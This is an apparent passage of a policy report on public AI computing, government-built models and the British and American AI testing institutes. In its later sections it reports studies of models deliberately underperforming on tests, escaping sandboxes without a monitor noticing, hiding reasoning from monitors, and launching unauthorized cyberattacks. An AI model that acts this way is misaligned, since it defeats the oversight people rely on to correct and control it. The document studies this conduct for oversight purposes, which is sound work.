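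By October 2025, the EU had chosen 19 "AI factories", centres that combine a supercomputer with training and technical help, mainly for startups, small companies and researchers. The EU and its member states planned to spend about €10 billion on them and on other supercomputers between 2021 and 2027. JUPITER in Germany, the largest of these machines, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Companies that make small requests should get an answer within two working days, and those that make large requests should get one about ten working days after a cut-off date. The European Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each.

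The EU did not design the factories for the AI Office's use. The Commission could arrange for the Office to run tests at one, which might suit an investigation in which officials did not trust the developer's servers.

### Chip makers, cloud companies and donated credits

Almost all the large public machines depend on Nvidia. Its chips are in Isambard-AI and JUPITER, and will be in Solstice and Equinox. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, has also chosen Nvidia chips for its next two supercomputers at Los Alamos, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build (NNSA, 2026). A few machines use other chips, such as Dawn, which has Intel chips, and Lux, an Energy Department machine at Oak Ridge with AMD chips. But Nvidia and AMD both rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for their most advanced chips.

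Some of these suppliers have a financial interest in the companies that governments want to test. Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI and has agreed to invest in Anthropic. Nvidia has backed both, and Oracle rents OpenAI large amounts of computing power. Oracle is also a partner in Solstice and Equinox, and agreed to give the Energy Department immediate access to other AI computers.

Suppliers also donate resources to public computing programs. NAIRR has more than 25 private-sector partners, according to NSF. Microsoft has offered Genesis researchers $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years, enough to run about 760 chips continuously for that period at $2 per chip per hour. Nvidia is paying $77 million towards a set of open science models, slightly more than the $75 million from NSF. The Genesis consortium has more companies (157) than universities (142).

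A government that rents computing power from a cloud company depends on its supplier more than one that buys chips. Nvidia cannot monitor or cancel the tests run on chips it has delivered, although the buyer still needs its software, spare parts and next generation of chips. A cloud company can suspend an account or raise its prices. A company that donates cloud credits can let them run out after researchers have moved their data and software to its system.

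### Computers cleared for classified work

Agencies should not run classified tests, such as the hacking tests under Executive Order 14409, on an ordinary commercial cloud. But few AI chips are in buildings and on networks that the government has approved for classified work.

Salvador and colleagues give the example of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East and acquired 28 H100 chips for classified work in 2025. Its chief data officer called this a "really huge, significant amount" of computing power and knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much on classified networks. These chips would take about 283 years to perform 10^26 operations.

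The 28 chips could still be useful for testing. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 2,240. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes plus working space, so the chips could run one or perhaps two copies. Fully retraining the same model can take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16,000 gigabytes, which would require about 200 chips. The agency could therefore test such a model, but would have to retrain it with more limited methods that use less memory.

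Salvador and colleagues propose a secure data centre with at least 100,000 H100s or the equivalent, perhaps within 18 months. At $2 per chip per hour, a year's use of that many chips would be worth $1.75 billion. They want it mainly so that the armed forces and intelligence agencies can use AI on secret data. Testing alone would not justify a centre that large. With a thousand chips, a year's use of which would be worth $17.5 million, an agency could retrain large models and run many tests at once.

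Under the proposal, established cloud companies would help build the centre and might own part of it or share its revenue. This would save public money at first, but a company that had also invested heavily in a frontier developer could then have a stake in the centre where officials tested that developer's models. The government could reduce this risk by owning the test machines outright and hiring the company only to build them.

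### Independence or subsidy

Supporters of public compute argue that it frees researchers from the pressure to please the companies whose computers they use. Critics reply that the money spent on it goes to the same large companies. In 2021 two research groups, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, argued that a national research resource built on commercial clouds would strengthen the technology industry's power.

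The critics are right about where much of the money goes, but the subsidy is small for the companies that receive it. Nvidia's yearly sales exceed $200 billion, so the Energy Department would add less than 1% to them even if it spent its whole $1.2 billion request on Nvidia chips. Because public orders are small, governments also have little power to bargain over prices or delivery dates when chips are scarce.

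How independent researchers become depends on how they get their computing time. A team that retrains an open-weight model on Isambard-AI does not depend on OpenAI or Anthropic, and Nvidia has no practical way to stop it. Using donated Microsoft credits to study OpenAI's models gives a team much less independence. Governments could therefore get more independence for their money by paying for the computing time used in safety research and leaving donated credits for subjects such as materials science, where the donor has less at stake.

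Public ownership does not guarantee independence from the government either. Officials decide which projects get time on a publicly owned computer, and an administration that wants faster AI development may give little to researchers who look for reasons to slow it down. Independent scientists could choose the projects instead, and officials could be barred from reassigning a fixed share of computing time reserved for safety work.

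### Closed models

A government cannot run a closed model without the weights, however many chips it owns. The UK's AI Security Institute could test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release because OpenAI let it. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models' cyber safeguards were off, which only OpenAI could arrange. Having the $168 for each run would not have been enough without OpenAI's permission.

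Public machines can run open-weight models, but these are less capable than the best closed models. In the UK AI Security Institute's internal tests in 2025, they were six to ten months behind at cyber tasks. The institute later found a narrower gap, using results up to February 2026, but warned that open-weight models might not match the larger advances that followed. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol, from a generation that OpenAI introduced in June, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra, a few months newer, succeeded in every run it completed. Officials who could test only models several months old would have learned of this ability too late.

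A government also could not solve the problem by spending $139 million to train its own model. That model would have different abilities and flaws, so testing it would reveal little about whether OpenAI's model was safe.

Public chips would be much more useful if the law also gave officials the models' weights, as S.5061 would and as the EU's rules already allow. Even then, a model might not run well on those chips. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, which it designs itself, and a government with only Nvidia chips would have to adapt the software. If the adapted model made more mistakes, officials might underestimate how dangerous the original was. For some models, an access law would therefore also need to give officials time on the kind of chips the developer uses.

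## AI models trained by governments

Governments can also train their own AI models. Switzerland and Singapore have paid for public models, and some Americans want a federal laboratory or a public AI service. Supporters often combine three aims: replacing commercial models in public services, teaching officials how developers make models, and letting researchers test models whose training they know completely.

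These aims call for different models. An immigration office that translates confidential letters needs a model its staff would choose over a commercial one, and someone to keep it running. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026), which draws on work at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), argues that training a model is not enough to make a country independent, because the country must also adapt the model and run it for users. Officials can learn how training works from a model that nobody ever uses, as long as they do some of the training themselves. A model built as a test subject can be small and out of date if its builders kept complete records.

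### Switzerland's Apertus

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. It comes in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights). According to Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025), the team trained the models on 15 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) in 1,811 languages. They used only openly available text and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI data collection, even when copies from before the opt-out existed.

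Training the larger version took 6.74 × 10^24 operations. This is about a fifteenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and less than the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks. The team has therefore had no practice meeting the extra safety duties that EU law places on developers of such models.

The Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the project, began in December 2023 with more than 10 million chip-hours on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer. It also received 20 million Swiss francs from the group of federal institutions to which both universities belong. This grant covers 2025 to 2028, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*.

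*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model's main training run took about three months and more than 6 million chip-hours. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, renting that much computing power would cost about $12 million. The run used about 6% of the chip-hours that the 10,752 Nvidia chips in the main part of Alps can supply in a year, but at its peak it occupied 4,096 of those chips, or 38%. The chip-hour total excludes preparation, experiments and later training.

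Much of the engineers' work was making a scientific supercomputer run one job for months. Early runs crashed or slowed unpredictably. The causes included a fault in the operating system that Nvidia's driver could trigger, a bug in an Nvidia compiler and a network setting that delayed urgent messages in heavy traffic. Nvidia and HPE, which supplied Alps, helped the centre solve such problems, and employees of both companies are among the paper's co-authors. The team also adapted its main training software from Nvidia's. Switzerland could train a model without an AI developer's permission, but it still needed its suppliers' help.

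The project relied on AI companies' models for some smaller tasks. The researchers used a classifier based on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to sort the examples that taught the first version to follow instructions. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's models graded some of the test answers for version 1.5, which came out in July 2026.

Apertus is a good test subject because the team published the weights, the code, the sources of the training data and copies of the model saved during training. The team also planted specially written passages in the training text for research on memorization and data poisoning (corrupting a model through its training data). The team used a training method meant to stop the model from reproducing its training text word for word, and found that the method worked even for passages that the model was trained on 128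 times. Outsiders could not easily run this test on a closed model because they would not know which passages were in its training data or how often they were repeated.

Apertus is much weaker as a general replacement for commercial models. On eight tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming, the larger Apertus model's average score before fine-tuning rose from 42.6% in the first version to 58.3% in version 1.5. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters averaged 82.8%. Apertus nearly matched the Qwen model on multilingual tests, scoring 52.3% against 53.6%. It also does well in languages that companies neglect. In blind ratings of translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, the small version of Apertus scored 77%, while a larger European model scored 3.5% and a small model from the French company Mistral scored zero. The raters were the researchers and people they knew,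 but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Apertus was downloaded four million times in its first year, though the project's community lead knew of only about 70 deployments outside the project. The canton of Ticino is moving its automated translation of administrative documents to Apertus, which lets the canton keep personal data in-house. But Liip, an agency that tested Apertus in a search tool for Zurich residents, has not used it in client projects, partly because the model's answers were not always faithful to their sources.

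Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus was not meant to compete with frontier models. By that standard, it has succeeded in at least one public service, translation for the canton of Ticino. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* explains that the canton still relies on a private company, Artificialy, which adapted the small version for it. But Ticino could switch contractors and keep the same underlying model, which it could not do with a rented closed model.

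### Singapore's SEA-LION and America's Olmo

Singapore began by training its own models and then switched to adapting existing ones. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), written partly by people who worked on SEA-LION and Apertus, Singapore decided in late 2022 to build a model, mainly to gain experience. The team trained two small models from scratch, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. It could not build on Meta's first Llama model because the licence did not allow commercial use.

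By the time the team started on the second version, companies had released better open-weight models under looser licences. Frontier models had also become far larger than anything the team could train on the text it could legally use. The team therefore trained existing models further on regional text. The fourth version shrank from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion because users in the region wanted a model that was cheaper to run.

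In the United States, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI makes Olmo, a family of models with published training data. The institute also leads the open science models project that the National Science Foundation and Nvidia are funding.

| | Apertus 70B, first version | SEA-LION v3 70B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Two Swiss universities and CSCS | AI Singapore | Allen Institute for AI |
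| Starting point | From scratch | Meta's Llama | From scratch |
| Tokens in main training | 15 trillion | 200 billion added | 6.1 trillion |
| Nvidia chips | Up to 4,096 | 192 | 1,024 |
| Chip-hours | More than 6 million | 76,160 | About 1.4 million |
| Cost at $2 an hour | About $12 million | About $152,000 | About $2.75 million |
| Is all the training data public? | Yes | No | Yes |

SEA-LION's team used about an eightieth of the computing time that Apertus took and produced a model suited to local languages. But its method depends on companies continuing to release good models under suitable licences. The resulting model is also less useful for research, because Meta has not published the data it used to train Llama. Another government's public model can reduce this dependence on companies, and AI Singapore has since built a version of SEA-LION on Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told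 Swissinfo that researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model.

The team also had to create data and tests that no company could supply. It sent people to interview farmers and migrant workers because little about their lives was online. It found no good tests in languages such as Lao and Khmer, so it wrote its own. Designing tests that measure the intended ability is a large part of a government evaluator's job, so it may be the most useful skill Singapore gained.

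### Small models for studying safeguards

Government researchers can train AI models to study safeguards without building a product for the public. In 2025 UK AISI worked with the nonprofit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford to find out whether a model trained without text about biological threats would be harder to misuse. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed risky documents from the training data, using a list of technical terms to flag candidates and an AI classifier to check them. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

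The researchers then attacked the models by training them further on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as models with existing safeguards added after training. Filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information if it was included with a question, for example by a search tool.

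Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so one of these models needed about 2.3 × 10^22 operations. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that is about 16,000 chip-hours, or $32,000. Even a small institute could afford to train and compare several such models that differ only in their training data. The finding may not hold for frontier models, because a more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology and chemistry.

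UK AISI also used retrained models to study hidden behaviour. In a 2025 exercise, one team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and another team tried but failed to identify them reliably. Training the models on a correct answer brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which could make them appear to have been underperforming deliberately. Because the first team knew which models were underperforming on purpose, the institute could count the second team's mistakes. It cannot do that with a developer's model, because there may be nobody who knows whether the model is hiding abilities.

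### Whether building models gives the state developers' knowledge

Lu and colleagues argue that a government learns to train models mainly through practice and failure, so one that waits builds up a "capability debt" and finds it harder to catch up, even as computing power gets cheaper. Some of them build public models and so have an interest in this conclusion, but the Swiss engineers' experience supports part of it.

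During reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, they found that two programs on the same machine sometimes chose the same network port. The chance of a clash was about 0.6% in a small job but 78% on 256 machines, so a team that had run only small jobs would probably never have noticed the fault. By the same reasoning, the Swiss team has probably never seen some of the faults that appear when a frontier developer uses 100,000 chips.

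Other lessons from training a model do carry over, such as what records a developer is likely to have. Apertus's engineers, for example, saved a copy of the model every 250 steps. An official who knew of this practice could ask a company for the copies from before and after a worrying change in behaviour, while one without training experience might ask only for the finished model.

Experience training models also helps officials check the compute that companies declare. Training Apertus took 6.74 × 10^24 operations over 6 million chip-hours, or about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. If a company said that a model had stayed below 10^26 operations, but its records showed 100 million hours on similar chips, the total at Apertus's rate would be about 1.1 × 10^26. An official with this experience would know to ask the company for an explanation, and there might be a good one, such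 as chips that often stood idle.

Governments that train their own models will find it harder to learn the methods that make frontier models better than public ones. Lu and colleagues note that many of the most effective training techniques are secret or poorly documented, and they advise governments to follow proven, published methods. This is a sensible way to save money, but a team that does so will learn mostly what companies have already chosen to share.

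The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, less than half of what Apertus took, and published many of the techniques that made this possible. A government could learn these techniques by reading DeepSeek's paper and trying them on a small model. To learn the unpublished methods of OpenAI or Anthropic, it would need access to those companies' records and staff.

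Officials also can't learn from public models how the most capable models behave. Damiano Binaghi, who heads deep learning at Artificialy, told Swissinfo that Apertus still trails other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. Apertus's builders are therefore unlikely to learn from it how to contain a model that can break into a well-defended network.

Even the knowledge a public project produces may not reach the officials who need it. The people who trained Apertus work for universities and a computing centre, and many have left the project. Of the 17 people in the first version's core team, six were in the core team of 23 for version 1.5, two were among its 90 or so other contributors, and nine were on neither list. Some had probably finished their degrees and may have gone to work for an AI developer. A government that wanted to keep this knowledge would have to offer some of them permanent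 jobs or send its own testers to work on the next version.

Building its own models would give a government only some of the knowledge that AI developers have. It would help the government understand training in general, but would reveal little about how a company trained a particular frontier model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Governments can also start with open-weight models instead of training their own. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis to calculate how far these models trailed the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six.

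By comparison, Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy told Swissinfo that the first Apertus was already about two years behind the best American models at release. Both figures are rough, but a public agency that mainly wants performance would do better to adapt an existing open-weight model than to train one from scratch. On Raschka's figures, an American agency that avoided Chinese models for security reasons would be about three months further behind.

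A small lag in scores does not mean a small lag in knowledge, because someone who downloads Kimi gets the finished weights but not the experience of making them. The estimate also leaves out unreleased models and averages over many abilities. Open-weight models have sometimes been further behind at particular tasks, as UK AISI found with hacking in 2025.

Researchers who study safeguards have to choose between a model whose training is fully documented, such as Apertus, and one closer to the frontier, such as Kimi. They could use small, documented models to find out what causes a behaviour, then repeat the test on the best open-weight model to see whether the result holds. This would cost much less than training a capable model, but it depends on a handful of companies continuing to release weights. If they stopped, governments could keep the copies they had but would fall steadily further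 behind the frontier.

### A national laboratory or a public option

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a permanent, federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department. Like the centres of this type discussed earlier, it could pay more than the civil service. Its researchers could also publish their work, which the federation thinks would attract people who are tired of company secrecy.

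The laboratory would mostly experiment on models trained by others, and the federation expects this to require millions of dollars' worth of compute a year. It might also build small models from scratch. A trial version would employ dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the federation points to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of $130 million. At the $350,000 per expert assumed earlier, that budget would cover about 370 people and leave nothing for compute. A laboratory that competed with industry for staff would therefore have to be smaller than the institute or cost more.

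Recent centres of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up after being announced. If the department announced this one in January 2027, it would probably open in mid-2028. The law requires a department to have enough expertise to judge the centre's work. The federation suggests that CAISSI (called by its earlier name, CAISI, in the proposal) could provide oversight. The centre would therefore add to the government's own experts but could not replace them.

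The laboratory would also have a conflict of interest, because it would look for security flaws in American models while supporting efforts to export them. Finding a model unsafe would make it harder to sell abroad. The federation argues that trustworthy testing helps exports in the long run, which may be true, but a manager under pressure to produce good trade figures might not wait that long. Commerce could reduce this conflict by giving export promotion to another office.

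Others argue for a public option, a government service that exists alongside private ones, as public libraries exist alongside bookshops. The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman, who co-wrote a book on public options, and Eyre set out a plan for AI from Vanderbilt University in October 2023. They argued that the US government had capable technologists but far too few, and relied too much on consultants. They proposed an AI Service to advise and support federal agencies, and a Technology Administration to coordinate the government's technology offices.

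The 2023 plan focused on people. In 2024, Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued that the government should also build and run its own AI systems. One advantage would be bargaining power, because an agency with a usable model of its own can refuse a supplier's terms. But this power depends on how good the public model is. Ticino can turn down a commercial translation service because Apertus translates well, but it would be in a weaker position if it needed help with programming.

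Public services can also disappear quickly. Sitaraman and Eyre modelled their AI Service on the US Digital Service, which improved government websites. In January 2025 President Trump turned that office into the US DOGE Service, and weeks later his administration closed 18F, a similar team that built software for agencies. Congress could better protect a new AI service by creating it in law and funding it for several years.

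### Cost, speed and the state's own interests

The $12 million for Apertus's main training run could instead employ 34 government experts for a year at the rate assumed earlier. Swissinfo reports debate even within Switzerland about how much public computing power the project should get. Its supporters can reply that Switzerland already owned Alps and that anyone can now use the model for free, but this reply is weaker for a country that would have to rent the chips. Governments could teach officials and study safeguards with models like UK AISI's, which would cost far less.

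Public projects are also slow. Version 1.5 of Apertus came out ten months after the first, and the official roadmap schedules version 2.0 for 2027. In *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), Public AI, which offers the model internationally, promises version 2.0 in "months, not years", but companies also release new models every few months. Slowness is a serious problem for a public service that competes with commercial ones. It matters less for Romansh translation, where companies have made little effort, and hardly at all for an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model.

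A state with its own model may also find it hard to regulate AI fairly. It might set standards that its model happens to meet, or overlook a flaw that it would punish in a company's product. Governments already face a milder version of this conflict as large customers of AI companies, so even those that don't build models need a regulator that is separate from the offices that buy them. Switzerland's arrangement offers some protection, since universities lead the project and publish enough for outsiders to check their work.

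Political control is a greater worry. Lu and colleagues list a government's ability to decide how a model handles history, national identity and political debate as an advantage of ownership. Citizens may see this as a danger, especially where the press is weak. A company can also limit what a state does with AI by refusing certain uses, as Anthropic did when it denied the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. A government with an equally capable model of its own would not need the company's consent.

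Apertus's team addresses part of this problem by publishing the principles it trained the model to follow, along with the data and weights. Publishing them is fairly safe while more capable models are already free to download. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers, Apertus 1.5 scored 56% and the Qwen model scored 70%. If a government trained a model that matched the most capable ones, publishing the weights would let anyone remove its safeguards. But if the government kept them secret, the public would have to rely on the government's account of its model, just as the government now relies on companies' accounts of theirs.

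## The British and American institutes compared

In November 2023, the British and American governments each announced a body to test frontier models. UK AISI and its American counterpart, now called CAISSI, both need developers' consent to see unreleased models. But UK AISI has about eight times the budget and publishes often, while CAISSI has had no permanent director since July 2026 and has stopped publishing its research. Comparing their records gives some idea of how much a testing body can achieve with money and staff but without a legal right of access.

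### Budgets, staff and legal powers

UK AISI belongs to DSIT, the British science and technology department, which gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to spend £60 million a year on it from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The planned £60 million is about $80 million at the October 2026 exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American centre, CAISI, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Lori Trahan's office puts CAISI's funding at $15 million, which would make the planned British budget about five times as large.

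| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £60 million, or about $80 million (2026/27) | $10 million (fiscal 2026) |
| Technical staff | More than 100 (2025/26) | At most 28 on its own budget (estimate, fiscal 2026) |
| Power to compel access | None (December 2026) | None (December 2026) |
| Compute | Priority use of public AI computers (promised in 2023) | No announced share of the Energy Department's AI computers (December 2026) |
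| Publications | Nine blog posts from late July to 26 October 2026, and two reports in December | Latest listed assessment covers a model released in June 2026 |
| Leadership | Chief executive in post (December 2026) | Acting director (since July 2026) |
| Political control | Science department; its vice-chair also advises the government's AI Taskforce (September 2026) | Commerce Department; informal reporting to a White House office (November 2026) |

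The estimate of 28 comes from the earlier illustration, in which each government expert costs $350,000 a year. At that rate, 100 technical staff would cost UK AISI $35 million and leave $45 million of its budget for compute, other employees and grants. CAISI would have almost nothing left for these after paying 28 technical staff.

The difference could grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises UK AISI another £120 million but does not state the period the money covers. If the government spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year, or about $134 million.

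In June 2026, the US House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill that would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount in committee but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the work would cost.

Neither institute has the European Commission's legal powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give UK AISI statutory powers, the minister, Clark (2025), replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. When asked that October about binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025) instead described the institute's research in *AI Security Institute*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since named independent verification as one of four principles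 for AI, but Khan (2026) notes in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that his government has not committed to new laws.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, CAISSI's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking and chemical weapons. The National Security Agency runs the classified tests under Executive Order 14409, so the American government may know more about new models than CAISSI's budget and publications suggest.

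### CAISSI since April 2026

CAISSI has had three heads since April 2026. Collin Burns and Chris Fall each served briefly before Arvind Raman became acting director in July. Raman had taken over NIST, the centre's parent institute, on 30 June. The department told Axios in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The latest assessment that NIST lists is of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The model is open-weight, so the centre did not need Z.ai's permission to test it. In July the centre and UK AISI also published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The centre has not published findings on the models that American companies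 released in the autumn.

The centre had the same $10 million budget in the years when it was publishing reports, so a small budget does not explain why the reports stopped. Staff departures, the lack of a permanent director or a political decision could each be responsible. More money alone might not bring the reports back.

### Reporting to the White House

The centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The story relies on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

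Critics fear that political appointees could change or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. In September President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord, and his administration has not said how it will check that they comply. If the centre found that one of those companies had poor safeguards, the finding would embarrass both the company and the White House. An official could delay the report until the company had released its next model, without falsifying any result.

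The centre's mandate already creates a similar conflict. Besides testing American models, the centre must oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international standards. If it reported that an American model was dangerous, it would give foreign governments a reason to regulate that model.

Others argue that working closely with the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Small agencies often struggle to get attention, and one with an acting director may find it especially hard to win a dispute with a large department. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". He wanted it to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". This would help the centre keep up with AI companies,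 but would also bring in more testers who expect to return to industry.

The president has also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, lists Scott Kupor among its four leaders. Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, which can approve salaries above $253,100, so his support could help the centre hire. But the Force has no statutory authority, and a later president could abolish it. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that another of its leaders, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let companies form their own body to set safety standards. If he does, the White House might have less reason to fund a strong public tester.

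UK AISI works closely with its head of government too. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. On 29 November the institute wrote to Burnham, and his office published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. The institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

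Access to a leader can thus give testers influence without silencing them. Critics of the American arrangement probably worry less about this closeness than about its combination with informal reporting and an end to publication, since outsiders cannot see what the centre found or whether anyone changed it. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the centre to send each report to Congress and the White House at the same time, much like the FRONTIER Act's rule for IVOs.

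Publication in Britain also depends on political goodwill. Burnham's office chose to release the letter, and a later prime minister could keep the next one private.

### The hacking test of December 2026

On 1 December UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Unlike earlier networks, it had no deliberate weak point for models to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin reports that the fastest successful run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before on its simulated networks. A setup mistake gave the models some extra access at the start, and no defenders were active, so the results do not show that the models could break into any well-run company.

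UK AISI supplied the network and the people who could interpret the attacks. OpenAI lent the unreleased model with its safeguards off, and also had to give the testers enough use of it. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs of the median length, 15.4 hours, would take 185 hours one after another, nearly twice the 96 hours in four days, so the institute had to run several at once. It could not have done this if OpenAI had set a low limit on use.

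OpenAI released the model within about a week of the test. If the institute had found an unexpected danger, OpenAI would have had little time to fix it and no legal duty to delay the release. The findings supported OpenAI's view that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The test was a useful check on OpenAI's judgement, but it did not show what would have happened if the institute had disagreed.

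Four days is also much less than the 21 days that S.5061 would guarantee American testers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found in July that some testers were getting far less time with new models before release, while the cost of compute was rising. More funding can pay for more attempts per day, but it cannot make a developer give testers longer access.

### The report on monitoring

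A day later the institute published a report on whether people can still oversee AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help. Companies often use a second model, called a monitor, to watch an agent's actions and read its written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

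凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier models managed only problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have nothing to read in such cases.

The researchers also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of the trials. When it did try to escape from the most weakly protected sandbox, it succeeded undetected 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If the refusal rate was the same in that sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all trials there. The monitor caught almost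 every escape that required the most complicated actions.

The institute made these findings by testing models before their release. Anthropic provided an early version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards. In another experiment, the researchers asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning and then checked whether they had. Developers probably had to provide the full reasoning for this experiment instead of the usual summary.

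The newest model in the report, code-named DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts. The institute has not said who made it. British officials presumably know, but a company deciding which model to buy, or a foreign government deciding which to investigate, cannot use the result. Voluntary access can thus give a government much of the information it lacked about a developer's models while leaving the public almost as uninformed as before.

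### Money and staff without legal power

UK AISI's record suggests that a well-funded institute can learn a lot without a right of access. It had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and more than 100 by the time of the 2025/26 annual report from its department, DSIT. It gained no legal powers over that period, but DSIT reports that it tested more than 30 advanced models and reached access agreements with the major frontier developers.

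Technical skill may help an institute gain access to models. A developer gets little from lending a model to a team that runs standard tests, but it may learn something from one that can break its safeguards. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute described testing the internal monitors that frontier developers use on their own models, which goes well beyond examining a finished product. A team of 28 with no money for compute would have less to offer developers in return for access.

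The institute has also published results that developers might not like. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks through other people's software more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Six weeks later OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The institute has also been open about its own failures. It disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organizations during one of its cyber tests, and in October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had done so.

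Neither institute has legal power over developers, so comparing them cannot show that money and staff matter more than legal power. It can only show how a well-funded institute and a poorly funded one fare when developers are free to refuse both. Even then, the institutes differ in more than budget. Britain has kept a stable policy on its institute under several governments, while the American one has changed its name twice and its head three times in 2026. The American government can also threaten developers with export controls, as it did in June, and can use the National Security Agency to run secret tests.

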